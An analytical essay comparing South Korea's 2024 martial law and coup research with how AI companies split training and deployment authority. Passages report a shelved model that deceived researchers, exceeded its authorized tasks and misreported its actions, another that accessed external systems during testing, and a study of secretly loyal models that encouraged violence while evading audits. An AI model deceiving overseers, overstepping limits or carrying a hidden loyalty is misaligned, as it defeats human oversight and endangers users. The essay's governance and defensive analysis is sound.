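Separating the preparation of forces from their use gave no comparable protection. Like the troops around the legislature in the hypothetical example, the special forces were already trained and equipped, so Park could not have stopped them by refusing to prepare them.

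But the division may have made the operation clumsier. Park told lawmakers that the martial law command post was never properly set up and that he had no organization able to give orders to the troops. The Joint Chiefs had staff trained to set up such a post and to give those orders. The minister avoided the officer whose job was to direct combat units, so he lost the use of that officer's staff and had to coordinate several commands himself.

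This may have lost him valuable minutes, but poor planning could also explain the delay. The trial court that sentenced Yoon said he did not appear to have planned the operation very carefully. It is also unclear whether an undivided army would have been safer. With operational command and a full staff, Park could have been more effective at either obstructing the minister or serving him, and his conduct that night gives some support to each possibility.

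### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted him of leading an insurrection, and in September another panel convicted five commanders of taking part in it. Yonhap's *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) lists the commanders' sentences, and Han Soo-hyun's *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열* (2026) lists those of Yoon and his minister.

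| Defendant | Post on December 3, 2024 | What the trial court found | Sentence at trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Led the insurrection | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defense minister | Took a leading part, second only to Yoon | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of Defense Counterintelligence Command | Prepared for a long time and planned the arrest of 14 people | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo | Head of Capital Defense Command | Sent troops to the Assembly and passed on the order to remove lawmakers | 15 years |
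| Moon Sang-ho | Head of Defense Intelligence Command | Planned to detain election officials and seize servers | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff and martial law commander | Issued the proclamation and asked the police to block the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of Army Special Warfare Command | Sent special forces to the Assembly, then cooperated with investigators | 9 years |

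The Seoul High Court is due to rule on Yoon's appeal on January 26, 2027. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty. Yoon denies intending to disable the Assembly and argues that a blockade lasting less than a day could not have done so.

The verdict on Park matches his limited role. The judges convicted him for what he did as martial law commander. They found too little evidence that he had joined in the planning, and prosecutors did not prove that he had sent troops to the Assembly.

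The longer prison sentences of Yeo, Lee and Moon suggest that the minister needed a few commanders with troops near the capital, and could do without an army chief as a partner. Yeo had discussed the plan with the minister and Yoon several times in advance, and Lee had written notes the day before on how to blockade the Assembly with a counterterrorism unit.

In a separate case, an appeals court on December 4, 2026 sentenced Yoon and the former minister to 23 years each, down from 30 at trial, for sending drones over Pyongyang in the weeks before martial law to create a pretext for it (Lee Yoon-seok, 2026, *12·3 비상계엄 선포부터 尹 '일반이적' 2심 선고까지*). The court found that the two had planned the flights together from the start and had harmed South Korea's military interests for Yoon's political benefit. It gave the former head of the Drone Operations Command a suspended sentence. In this case too,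 the two people with authority over every part of the armed forces had started the operation.

Courts have agreed less about civilians who failed to stop Yoon. A trial court called the events an "insurrection from above" and sentenced Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, to 23 years in prison. An appeals court reduced the sentence to 15 years. On November 19, 2026, the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that prosecutors must strictly prove that Han meant to subvert the constitution when he committed each act.

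### Rival forces and coups

Neither country alone can show how such divisions usually work. The closest statistical research covers a different arrangement, called counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up armed forces outside the regular army to guard against it.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. She recorded which countries had presidential guards, militarized police or militias that were independent of the army's command and close enough to the capital to intervene. She then compared how often coups were attempted and how often they succeeded.

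Coup attempts were less likely to succeed in countries with such counterweights. De Bruin argues that forces outside the army's command have their own reasons to resist, while officers in a single army are more likely to join whichever side seems to be winning. But she did not find that counterweights deterred attempts. Creating a new one made a coup attempt more likely in the following year, because regular officers resented the rival force. Resistance by counterweights can also turn a short coup into a civil war.

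Rulers who fear a coup are more likely to create guards. If guards are therefore most common where coups are most likely, a simple comparison will make them look less useful than they are. This is less of a problem for the finding about success, which compares attempts that had already begun, though countries with and without guards may still differ in other ways.

De Bruin's result does not apply to a division between force providers and force employers. A presidential guard has its own soldiers and weapons, so it can fight an army that rebels. An army chief who only trains soldiers has no comparable force to send against the commander who leads them. Rival forces make a coup risky on the day it is attempted, while separating the preparation of forces from their use mainly hinders slower efforts to take power.

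Both methods protect a ruler from officers, and they work whether or not the ruler is obeying the law. In January 2025, for example, weeks after the Assembly impeached him, Yoon used the presidential security service to resist investigators who had come to arrest him. The service, which exists to defend the president from attack, shielded him from the courts for a while. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence partly for that resistance.

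Political scientists call it a self-coup when a leader already in office unlawfully seizes more power. John Chin, Joseph Wright and David Carter, who compiled a historical dictionary of coups, counted 148 self-coup attempts between 1946 and 2020, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Chin and Wright described Yoon's failure as an exception, because most self-coups succeed. Ordinary coups succeed about half the time. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 removed the leader.

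A leader in office starts with large advantages, such as lawful command of the army and the power to appoint its officers. These advantages might explain why self-coups succeed more often, but leaders may also try them mainly when they expect to win. Neither dataset was designed to record whether the same officers prepare and command the regular forces, so it is impossible to tell from them whether dividing those jobs makes self-coups less likely or less successful.

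### Whom the division protects

Evidence from China and South Korea suggests that this kind of division mainly protects the ruler from officers. In China, breaking up offices that had obstructed his predecessor helped Xi, though purges and party rules probably helped him more. In South Korea, the division did little to protect the state, because the defense minister had authority over every officer he bypassed.

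On December 6, 2024, South Korea's acting defense minister pledged that troops would move only with the approval of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The pledge restores the normal line of operational command, and a commander who receives a suspicious call from the minister can ask whether the chairman has agreed. But a President can replace the chairman, and the next minister might ignore the pledge.

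In July 2025 South Korea's National Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar soldiers and police from entering its grounds without its Speaker's approval. The Speaker cannot physically stop troops from landing there by helicopter, but the Assembly's members elect the Speaker, and the President cannot dismiss the Speaker for refusing.

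## Who decides on training and on deployment in frontier AI companies?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models train them and then deploy them, much as a military prepares forces and then uses them. Training produces a model and shapes its behavior, and deployment puts it to work for customers or the company's own staff. At OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, the chief executive has authority over both training and deployment, though Anthropic's chief executive shares the main decisions with a second officer.

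The best public evidence of who decides is in the companies' safety frameworks, which describe how each company tests for dangerous abilities and who acts on the results. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by the time GovAI, an AI governance research group, published its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The frameworks cover severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so they don't apply to many ordinary decisions about research and products.

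### Starting and continuing a training run

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted access to outside systems. For internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For external deployment, it adds protections against misuse by customers.

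The rules are least specific about who may start a training run. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or their designee makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model. Its appendix on decision-making contains no separate step for approving a training run.

A safety judgment can still delay training if a model is dangerous enough. OpenAI uses two risk levels, High and Critical. A High model could significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open a new route with no ready precedent. High models need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

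In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical cyber abilities, so it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

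Between those two dates, OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's concern to the early evidence about Astra and to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

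eWeek attributed the pause to the company and named no official who had ordered it. The two people it quoted on the changes were both research leaders, chief scientist Jakob Pachocki and vice president of research Amelia Glaese. Research leaders therefore probably help decide when training stops, but it is unclear whether they could have ordered this pause themselves.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for smaller emergencies. If its safety and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process that set it off. Because work stops by default, a manager who wants to continue gains nothing by delaying.

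In late September, OpenAI proposed something similar for whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the detailed framework. If it makes the documentation compulsory, whoever can reject the documents will gain some control over training.

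Anthropic names the people responsible for training more directly. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who oversees the policy and approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models.

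Anthropic publishes these assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every new model. So although the chief executive and the officer have authority over training, they do not necessarily sign a Risk Report before each run.

### Internal use and public release

Employees often use a model before customers can. OpenAI applies its *Preparedness Framework* to significant agents that only its staff use, if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet California and European Union law, covers internal use, but only "in some cases".

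For Astra and similar models, OpenAI added monitoring of everything the models do and an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. The evaluation gives the staff who run it a chance to object before their colleagues start using the model.

Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it judges that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. These models include any that the company deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it reviews that decision in the next report. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of judging that an internal model poses significantly more of these risks than any model it has already analyzed publicly. Staff may therefore use a powerful model before outsiders learn of it, which weakens any check that applies only at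 public release.

OpenAI's process for a public release has more steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's dangerous abilities and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel from several parts of the company, reviews the report and may ask for deeper testing.
3. If the model crosses a risk threshold, staff describe the planned protections and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
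4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation, or recommends stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive or a designated person decides.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release or "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for limited periods, and may make decisions without it. Like Admiral Caudle in August 2026, the group can record an objection, but its superior can go ahead anyway. OpenAI employees may at least request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for sensitive information.

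Advisers can still have considerable real authority. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a vacancy in OpenAI's Safety Systems organization for a head of preparedness, who would set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. A busy chief executive must usually rely on the people who ran the tests, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, but one who badly wants to release a particular AI model can overrule them.

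At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, collect comments from other staff, and send the draft and comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's approval adds little protection if the chief executive can replace the officer, as in the invented example. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, and its description of the officer's post does not cover appointment or removal.

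### What a board can stop

A board committee can stop a release at OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) said its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, oversees major model releases. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent of OpenAI's business. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

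Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, wrote that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. It also noted that directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. That should make it easier for them to reject a profitable release. But the *Preparedness Framework* does not require a board vote before a release, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the board learns of it and intervenes.

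Anthropic's usual procedure also leaves the decision with management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, then promptly inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. The Trust can request an external review of a report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic added both powers in April (Anthropic, 2026).

The procedure changes when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger, so releasing one more adds little. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can refuse. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so management may have considerable influence over whether the exception applies.

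OpenAI allows a similar argument without making board approval a condition. If a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

Anthropic's exception is especially important because the company has given up a stricter rule. GovAI recounted that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide adequate protections. In February 2026, the company separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model, clearly leads its competitors, and lacks a strong argument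 that the risk is contained. Outside that case, more now depends on the judgment of the people in charge.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 |
| Training | No separate approval step for starting a run; Critical models need safeguards during development | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
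| Internal use, where the framework applies | Chief executive or designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Public release | Chief executive or designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power above them | The board may reverse a decision | The board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |

OpenAI's arrangements may soon change. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* because it considered the original, written largely in 2023, out of date for models that can hack on their own.

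### The lowest common superior

For decisions about severe risk, the lowest common superior is normally the chief executive at OpenAI, and the chief executive acting with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. Under both companies' frameworks, the same people decide on training and deployment, whereas in the US military one officer prepares a force and another of equal standing uses it. The main division at the companies is between those who assess the risks and those who decide whether to accept them.

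OpenAI's chief executive could designate someone else to decide on deployment. If that person also ran research, one subordinate would control both training and deployment, like a service chief who both trained and commanded troops. If that person ran only products, the chief executive would still be the lowest-ranking person with authority over both.

The frameworks also don't set out all of a company's reporting lines. Someone below the chief executive could manage the heads of both research and products and settle their everyday disputes about computing power or launch dates, even though decisions about severe risk go higher.

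At Google, the lowest common superior of training and deployment can be outside the unit that trains the models. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, but other parts of Google run products that use them, such as Search. For those products, the lowest common superior is the head of Google, whose superiors are at the parent company, Alphabet. For products that Google DeepMind runs itself, it can be Google DeepMind's own chief executive.

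Anthropic has acknowledged that a chief executive could be part of the danger. It recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. These controls would apply once AI can do the work of top research teams or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic does not promise to meet this industry-wide standard on its own, but its plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by insiders.

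### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell who stopped a model. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

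OpenAI's own staff judged GPT-6.1 Astra, and Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told The Wall Street Journal that it fell short of company standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and the other how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). It also tried to deceive researchers during testing, according to the Journal's report as recounted by Gangwar (*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

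Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or to someone he had designated. Jain explained why the model failed, but not who made that decision or what part the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee played. She may have had the authority to stop the release herself, in which case OpenAI's safety staff have something close to a veto. If she instead made a recommendation that Altman accepted, he could also have released the model over her objection.

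The case would be a better test of the safety staff's power if management had wanted to launch, but profit as well as safety may have favored waiting. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it already had a new model to sell, and customers have little use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to launch, since Gangwar reported that people expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help.

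Withholding a model from customers also does not prevent a company from using it. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, and the reasons it gave for shelving the release do not show whether its staff may use the model.

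## Would separating training from deployment limit a chief executive who controls both?

If an AI company gave training and deployment to different executives, neither could easily misuse its models alone. But the chief executive would still have authority over both and could dismiss either for refusing an order. The differences between AI models and soldiers also mostly weaken the split, because a person who controls training may not need anyone else's knowing help.

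A company's training department corresponds to the military's force provider, and its deployment department to the force employer. The chief executive corresponds to the Secretary of Defense, because each is the lowest-ranking person with authority over both sides. The board is most like the President because it can dismiss the chief executive, although a board is usually much less involved in daily decisions.

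The comparison is an inference, and no published work appears to make it in full. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) considers how heads of state, military officers and AI companies might each use AI to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) studies the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides for lessons on how AI companies should govern the models they use internally. Neither appears to treat training and deployment as a provider and an employer under one head.

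### What the split could do under one chief executive

The best argument for the split concerns people below the chief executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) warned that junior researchers and engineers can reach a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while attracting less attention than an executive would. Some insiders may also work for a foreign government. Dave Banerjee expects several states to have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI can do AI research (*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, 2026).

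After training and deployment are separated, such an insider can alter a model or deploy it, but cannot do both alone. The insider needs an accomplice in the other department, or must hope that it accepts the altered model without noticing the change. Like a service chief in the invented country, the insider cannot replace an unwilling colleague in that department.

Separating training from deployment would limit a chief executive mainly by creating witnesses and records. An improper request that requires both departments to act may reach two managers instead of one, and the handover gives each department a reason to record what it received and tested. Either manager could tell the board, a regulator or a court, as South Korean officers did after the night of martial law.

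The prospect of such testimony might prevent an attempt. Banerjee argued that defenders only have to make secret tampering hard enough, and the consequences of discovery severe enough, to deter a rational person. A chief executive can fire a witness, but the witness will still remember the request and may have less reason to stay silent.

### An invented company with four people

Suppose a company has a chief executive, a head of training, a head of deployment and a head of security. Before the company separates training from deployment, the heads of training and deployment have the same access, so either can alter a model and deploy it. Afterwards, the head of training can only alter models and the head of deployment can only deploy them. The head of security keeps the records of what everyone does and can lock the other two heads out, but cannot alter or run a model.

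The chief executive has authority over all three throughout, and before the split can also use every system personally. The table shows who could carry out each improper act without help. It gives two versions of what happens after the split, one in which the chief executive keeps personal access to every system and one in which he or she has to act through the others.

| Improper act | Before the split | After it, if the chief executive keeps full access | After it, if the chief executive has no direct access |
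|---|---|---|---|
| Alter a model so that it serves one person | Chief executive, head of training, head of deployment | Chief executive, head of training | Head of training |
| Put an unapproved model to work | Chief executive, head of training, head of deployment | Chief executive, head of deployment | Head of deployment |
| Alter a model and put that same model to work | Chief executive, head of training, head of deployment | Chief executive | Nobody |
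| Erase the records | Chief executive, head of security | Chief executive, head of security | Head of security |

Separating training from deployment prevents the head of either one from both altering a model and deploying it alone. A chief executive who keeps full access loses nothing and becomes the only person able to do both. The reform in the invented country had a similar effect.

The last column describes a real limit. A chief executive without direct access needs the head of training to alter the model and the head of deployment to put it into use, and either could refuse. The head of security could also refuse, and can lock either of them out or preserve the evidence.

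That limit weakens if the chief executive can replace the department heads. As with the officers in the invented country, a new head of training may agree to what the last one refused. The chief executive could also undo the split without formally abolishing it, either by making one compliant person acting head of both departments or by ordering the head of security to grant direct access.

A chief executive may also have months to find a compliant head of training, whereas the defense minister in Seoul had only hours to replace officers who held back. But several senior departures within a few months might lead the board to ask questions.

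If the chief executive can replace everyone except the head of security, both improper acts remain possible, but the records should survive. If the chief executive can replace the head of security too, the board and the courts may have little evidence except what former employees remember.

Real executives probably fit the third column better than the fourth. Banerjee and Aarne wrote that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need and may influence internal reviews. They cited the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as warnings about concentrated power without accountability. All three companies had separate departments for different functions, but their deceptions lasted for years.

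### When the person who trains a model needs nobody else

The table's answer of "nobody" holds only if the head of deployment would notice an altered model. An army chief who trains soldiers has limited influence over what they do later under another officer's command, but training an AI model can shape how it behaves wherever anyone uses it. The head of training could therefore alter a model and hand it over in the normal way, and the head of deployment could then use it without knowing about the change.

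The main example is a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without users, auditors or operators being told. The paper lists hostile states and AI company executives among the possible beneficiaries.

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says these loyalties can be narrow or broad. A model with a narrow loyalty takes one fixed action, and only after a particular signal. If the loyalty were broad, the model would look for chances to help the beneficiary in everything it did and decide for itself how to help. Researchers have built narrow versions, but whether current methods can produce broad ones is an open question.

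One reader of Banerjee's essay objected that loyalty is hard to apply to language models, which lack the continuity of a person. The definition avoids most of this difficulty because it depends on whom a model's actions benefit and who knows about it, not on whether the model has anything like a person's feelings of allegiance.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it. The case shows that behavior favoring one person can get through a company's release process, though it does not establish that anyone deliberately made the model loyal to Musk.

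### Whether auditors can find a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors could detect a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to favor a particular politician. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The encouragement appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to produce it, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

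Lamerton and Roger tested black-box audits, in which an auditor questions a model without looking inside it. They varied how much the auditor knew, from only that models can have hidden objectives to full knowledge of whom the model served and when. Unless the auditor knew the politician's name, five questioning techniques never exposed the loyalty, and an automated auditing tool could not reliably tell the altered models from ordinary ones. When the auditor did know it, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts on one model, and most techniques worked far less often.

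Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples by how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from the tainted part. One of the three top-rated samples did when about 3 percent was tainted. A single tainted sample could be enough to start an investigation.

These results suggest that the value of a split depends on what the deployment department is allowed to inspect. A department that receives only the finished model will probably miss a narrow loyalty. It has a better chance of finding one if it can also examine the training data, provided the head of training cannot decide which data it sees.

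The experiment was small, with 30 answers for each technique on each model, and its largest model was much smaller than today's leading systems. Lamerton and Roger also did not try methods for examining a model's internal workings, though such methods have detected simpler hidden behaviors in other research. Those methods might do better, but an attacker with more resources might produce a loyalty that is harder to find. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* identifies weaknesses in data checks, behavioral tests, studies of a model's internals and monitoring during use.

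Banerjee was more hopeful, arguing that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model acquires goals its developers did not intend. Every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and he estimated that about 25 people deserve the closest attention, including senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Auditors could test how a model behaves toward each of them.

Lamerton and Roger agreed that such a search is possible but warned about its cost, because auditors would have to test each person with each condition that might activate the loyalty. With 25 people, 100 plausible conditions and 20 test conversations per pairing, they would need 50,000 conversations. A large company could probably afford that, but its list of conditions would have to include the right one.

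Banerjee also expects that an attacker would have AI researchers do the technical work, which would mean instructing them in more or less ordinary language. A company could monitor those instructions more easily than it could monitor a highly capable AI. If it caught the attacker, it could fire them, press for prosecution and retrain the model.

These defenses are suited to stopping an attacker in the middle of the hierarchy. If the attacker is the chief executive, the people who read the messages work for the attacker, and only the board or the state can punish the chief executive. Banerjee worries most about company leaders and states. Senior executives can reach the training systems and bypass monitoring, and he expects them to be among the last people AI replaces.

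### Training departments also use the models

AI models increasingly help build their successors, so a training department is a major user of its own models. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. By November, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

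This makes it hard to decide where to divide training from deployment. If only a release to customers counts as deployment, the head of training controls both training and use for every model used inside the company. In the invented company, that person could alter a model and put thousands of copies to work on research without asking the head of deployment.

If internal use counts as deployment, the training department needs another department's permission to do its own job, and delays set the company back. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Companies in a close race therefore have a strong reason to remove approvals rather than add them.

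Internal use can also give a few people exclusive access to the strongest models. Stix and colleagues expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside their developers, and saw competitive reasons for companies to keep some of them internal. They warned that if AI rapidly accelerated a company's own research, the company could accumulate power without outsiders noticing, which might eventually disrupt democratic institutions. A chief executive would not need a secret loyalty to benefit from this, because sole control of a model much stronger than anyone else's might be enough.

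A secret loyalty would be more dangerous in a model that does AI research. Banerjee worries most that such a model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps train. One improper act in the training department could then affect later models long after the person responsible had left or the company had separated the two departments.

### When AI does the work of people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar stress three dangers: AI systems that serve only a few leaders, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. AI systems of the first kind could replace staff who might restrain a chief executive by refusing to cooperate.

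Today, leaders who want to seize power need many people to help them. In the 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that this limits them, because they have to offer justifications their supporters will accept. AI systems could replace those supporters and follow instructions with far fewer objections. His most extreme example is a robot army, which current law might let a government program to obey only the head of state.

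The same thing could happen in an AI company on a smaller scale. In the invented company, a chief executive without direct access needs the head of training because their staff do the work. If the chief executive can give the work to AI agents instead, the staff can no longer stop it by refusing. Unlike Colonel Cho's soldiers in Seoul, who took their orders through him, an AI agent may take orders from anyone with access.

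Companies have already partly moved in this direction. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI "leads", meaning that it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise and approve the results, rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Pistillo and colleagues found that people still set the overall direction of research and make the most consequential decisions about whether to proceed. Senior people make those decisions, and a chief executive can appoint or influence many of them. The people AI replaces first are more like the field officers in Seoul.

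Records are also less useful if nobody reads them. Anthropic's monitoring of its most-used internal platform flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People could therefore miss evidence of an improper order. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned about AI escaping human control, not about executives seizing power, but a lack of human review could make either easier.

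AI systems might instead refuse improper orders themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk at Planned Obsolescence, suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. These models could restrain a chief executive better than employees do, because dismissing a few objectors would not make the workforce more compliant. But whoever controls training decides what the models will refuse, so a dishonest chief executive would have even more reason to control training.

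Refusal by most AI systems may not be enough to stop a plot either. Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as an attempt to convince everyone in the armed forces that it will succeed. Soldiers tend to join the likely winner, as De Bruin also argued, so a minority can win if the majority stays passive. Davidson told AXRP that a plot could succeed with 10 percent of AI systems secretly loyal to one person if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, though he offered these numbers only as an illustration. A rule that models must stay out of political conflicts could therefore deny a plotter the help of most models without stopping the plot.

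One objection to this analysis is that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson agrees, but thinks takeovers by leaders already in office are more plausible, and cites Venezuela as a healthy democracy that lost its checks on power over many years. But Venezuela's leaders controlled a state, while a chief executive who wanted political power would have to start from a company or find an ally in government.

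A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a misaligned AI could take power in place of the people who use it to stage a coup. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the plan and could not easily use other people to control it. If that is right, even a chief executive who cares only about personal power has a reason to want independent checks on training.

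### Competitors, investors and the state

A chief executive also faces outsiders whom he or she cannot dismiss. An AI company has competitors that can hire its staff and test its public models, whereas the Secretary of Defense has no competing department. Investors can withhold money, somewhat as Congress can, and governments can investigate and prosecute. These outsiders may limit a chief executive more than dividing training and deployment between two subordinates would.

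Competition could help expose a secret loyalty. Someone who has tampered with one company's model has probably not tampered with its rivals' models, so Banerjee suggests that a government could buy models from several companies and have them check one another's work. This requires rivals of similar strength, but he thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead.

Cotra shares that concern. She wrote that the leading companies have been within a few months of one another, but that a few months could become a very large gap if AI greatly accelerated AI research. The police and the armed forces might then depend on the leading company's AI for protection, even against the company itself. The company could also keep its best model to itself. Keeping several companies level would be difficult, and a close race leaves less time for safety work. One of her proposals is to require companies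 to sell any model they use internally.

Davidson and colleagues fear exclusive access to very powerful AI. A group trying to seize power would have a large advantage if it controlled such AI and could deny similar systems to its opponents. Splitting training from deployment inside the leading company would not reduce its lead over other companies.

Outsiders can act only on what they know. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies report voluntarily and irregularly on how much of their research they have handed to AI, and that each uses its own measures. Even the most extensive independent assessment so far was published with most of its decisive evidence redacted. An investor or a regulator might therefore have the power to stop a chief executive but not know of any reason to use it.

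A chief executive who was helping a head of state seize power would have less to fear from prosecutors. Separating training from deployment could still help if the head of either one took evidence to a court, the legislature or the press.

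## How could the two functions be divided without a common superior?

Dividing training from deployment limits a chief executive only if someone involved is outside his or her control. One test for any proposal is whether a single person can appoint, dismiss, pay or overrule the people in charge of the two functions. Nobody can dismiss or overrule both Congress and the President, so the constitutional division between them passes this test. The invented company fails because its chief executive can do all four to the heads of training and deployment.

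Few proposals for AI companies would divide the two functions between equals, as the Constitution does. Most would leave the chief executive in charge of both and let someone else block, or at least inspect, one of them. That can be enough, since a person can stop a release without being able to train or run a model.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

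On paper, the board passed the test. Altman could not dismiss the other directors, who could dismiss him without anyone's consent. But the employees and Microsoft could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere, so they had more real authority than the board. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares.

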